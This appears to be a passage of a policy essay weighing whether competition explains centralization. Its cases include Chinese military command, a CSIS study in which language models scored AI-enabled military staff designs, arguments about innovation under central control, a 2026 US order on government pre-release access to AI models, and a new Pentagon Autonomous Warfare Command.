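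If RAND is right, competition favors a less centralized Chinese military, but the Party's wish for control works against it. That is the opposite of the usual argument, in which rivalry centralizes states that would rather stay dispersed. It also suggests that political choice can outweigh competitive pressure for a long time. China hasn't fought a large war since 1979, so any weakness in how it commands its forces has done it little harm. And the judgment that delegation works better comes from American analysts, whose own military's official doctrine favors delegation.

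### How AI-enabled staffs scored

In the CSIS study *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) try to compare ways of organizing command around AI. They argue that today's military headquarters, which divide officers into sections for intelligence, operations, supply and so on, are too slow. They designed three replacements based on sociological theories about how people and organizations share knowledge. The team used AI language models and three workshops of experienced officers to develop and criticize the designs. It then considered how each would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of missile strikes and a landing.

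ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rated the designs in each campaign:

| Design | How it works | People needed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each staff section works through its own AI agent | Most of the three | 3.59 |
| Relational | Teams of AI agents offer competing plans, and a commander or a few officers choose among them | Fewest | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | People and AI agents keep revising plans together as conditions change | In between | 4.39 |

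The statistically significant differences show only that the language models' ratings differed by more than chance would explain. The models judged written descriptions, and no staff commanded troops, even in an exercise. The models may have favored a design whose description emphasized speed, feedback and adaptation. Even so, they did not always prefer the Adaptive Staff. Against a landing, Claude strongly preferred the Relational Staff, and ChatGPT slightly preferred it.

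The results are also weaker evidence against centralization than they first appear. All three designs spread information more widely than a traditional headquarters does, but they also use fewer people. If centralization means moving decisions to fewer people, even the winning design centralizes somewhat, though it still keeps people in charge. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes the Adaptive Staff as a continuous loop between humans and AI agents that draw on doctrine and history.

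Jensen and Strohmeyer also acknowledge some advantages of central control. Decentralized agents can work against each other unless they follow a common logic. A landing may require quick orders from the top, and constant revision could get in the way. But they think human judgment could prevent escalation early in a blockade, as it did when Soviet submarine commanders showed restraint during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

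According to CSIS's page on the study, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer works at Scale AI, which sells AI to the military. Both organizations have an interest in the conclusion that headquarters need AI, though that is no reason to reject the study's proposals. Its main recommendation is to run several years of real experiments, which would be much better evidence than the scores.

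### Many attempts at once

Over a longer period, a country's strength depends on what it invents. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues that central control works well for improving known technology but badly for discovering new technology. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite but fell behind in computing, where its centrally controlled electronics center at Zelenograd couldn't match the competing firms of Silicon Valley. Japan coordinated its industries closely, and by 1980 its autoworkers were 17% more productive than American ones. It then lost ground when innovation moved to software.

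The Japanese figure, an edge of 1.17 in a mature industry, is a rare measurement of what coordination might be worth. Better factory methods explain much of that edge, so the part due to coordination between firms was probably smaller. Japan was also a democracy with several competing carmakers, so the advantage didn't require one authority to run everything.

Frey's argument has a simple mathematical basis. If each project has a 5% chance of finding a breakthrough, the chance that at least one of 20 independent projects succeeds is 64%. A single project with all the money would need a 64% chance of success to do as well. But the projects may share mistaken assumptions, which would reduce the benefit of having many. A central authority can also run several projects at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it tried different ways of making bomb material and developed two types of bomb. The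 danger is that the same few people decide which projects to end.

A centralized rival might also let others explore and then copy what works. The Soviet Union tried this in the late 1960s, when it chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and remained years behind. Copying is easier in AI, since the best downloadable Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only months. A country that disperses power could lose much of its advantage in invention unless it put new ideas to use faster than its rival.

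Some of Frey's evidence about AI is out of date. To argue that making models larger isn't enough, he noted that they had scored only about 5% on a reasoning test called ARC, but OpenAI's o3 had already passed 75% on the original version of that test in December 2024. Today's AI industry also complicates his case, because American AI advanced quickly even though a few companies dominated the industry. By his figures, Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI had about 70% of the commercial market for language models in 2025, and Nvidia supplied about 92% of the specialized chips used to train them.

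Frey worries that this concentration will slow later progress, and that China is making the same mistake by steering licenses, credit and contracts toward politically loyal companies. His history is a stronger argument for keeping several independent developers than for breaking AI into hundreds of small firms, because training a leading model costs so much. The history is about control of the economy, and it suggests that a government that merged its AI companies to win a race could slow its own progress. Merging might not have that effect if AI took over research and one system could explore thousands of different ideas, but copies of one system might share the same blind spots.

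### American control over new models

In June 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

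Rivalry explains part of this. Hendrix (2026) describes the June 12 directive in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* as an order to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Such an order can keep a capability from rivals, and early access can help the government fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. But the United States already had the best models. Like the leader Davidson describes, which blocks diffusion, it was trying to protect a lead rather than catch up in order to survive.

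Competition explains the form of control even less well, because a law with published rules and court review could give officials the same 30 days while leaving them less personal power over companies. By mid-October, the administration hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, is more favorable but faults it for not making its oversight mandatory.

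The administration could reply that Congress is slow and that detailed rules would reveal to rivals what the government fears. That might justify an emergency order and some secret technical tests, but it is a weak reason to hide which models the system covers. The government plausibly wants early access because of competition, but its choice to rely on discretion looks mainly political. The immediate effect is to centralize control of the economy, and an administration that can delay a company's product without clear rules may also gain political influence over that company.

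The episode also weakens the case for centralizing AI in advance, because the government forced the withdrawal of two leading models without owning their developer. A state could leave AI dispersed and intervene only when it found a specific danger, although officials might then be reluctant to give up their emergency powers.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It is meant to combine and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its work will cover autonomous and robotic systems across the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). A memo issued two months after the announcement sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal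 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Pentagon had already begun to centralize this work. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered a single manager to oversee programs for both drones and defenses against them. Yet the new command won't replace the services entirely. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

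Competitive necessity is a better explanation for a separate drone command than for the control of model releases. Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, and military services that protect their pilots' careers may adopt them too slowly. A separate command could buy compatible equipment, share lessons and overrule services that resist. The United States created a similar command, Special Operations Command, in 1987 after the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. It has its own budget and oversees training, but small teams still make many decisions in the field.

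Still, using drones well doesn't require one particular form of organization. In 2024, Ukraine created a separate central branch for unmanned systems, which spreads what works. But it also lets front-line units choose the drones they need and order them directly through an online marketplace, using points they earn for confirmed hits. Ukraine adopted this mixture under far more military pressure than the United States faces.

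The American command would centralize organization and purchasing first. It would centralize control over force only if fewer people could order an attack, or fewer had to agree to carry one out. That depends on who controls the software that assigns the drones' targets, and on whether local commanders can refuse or change an order.
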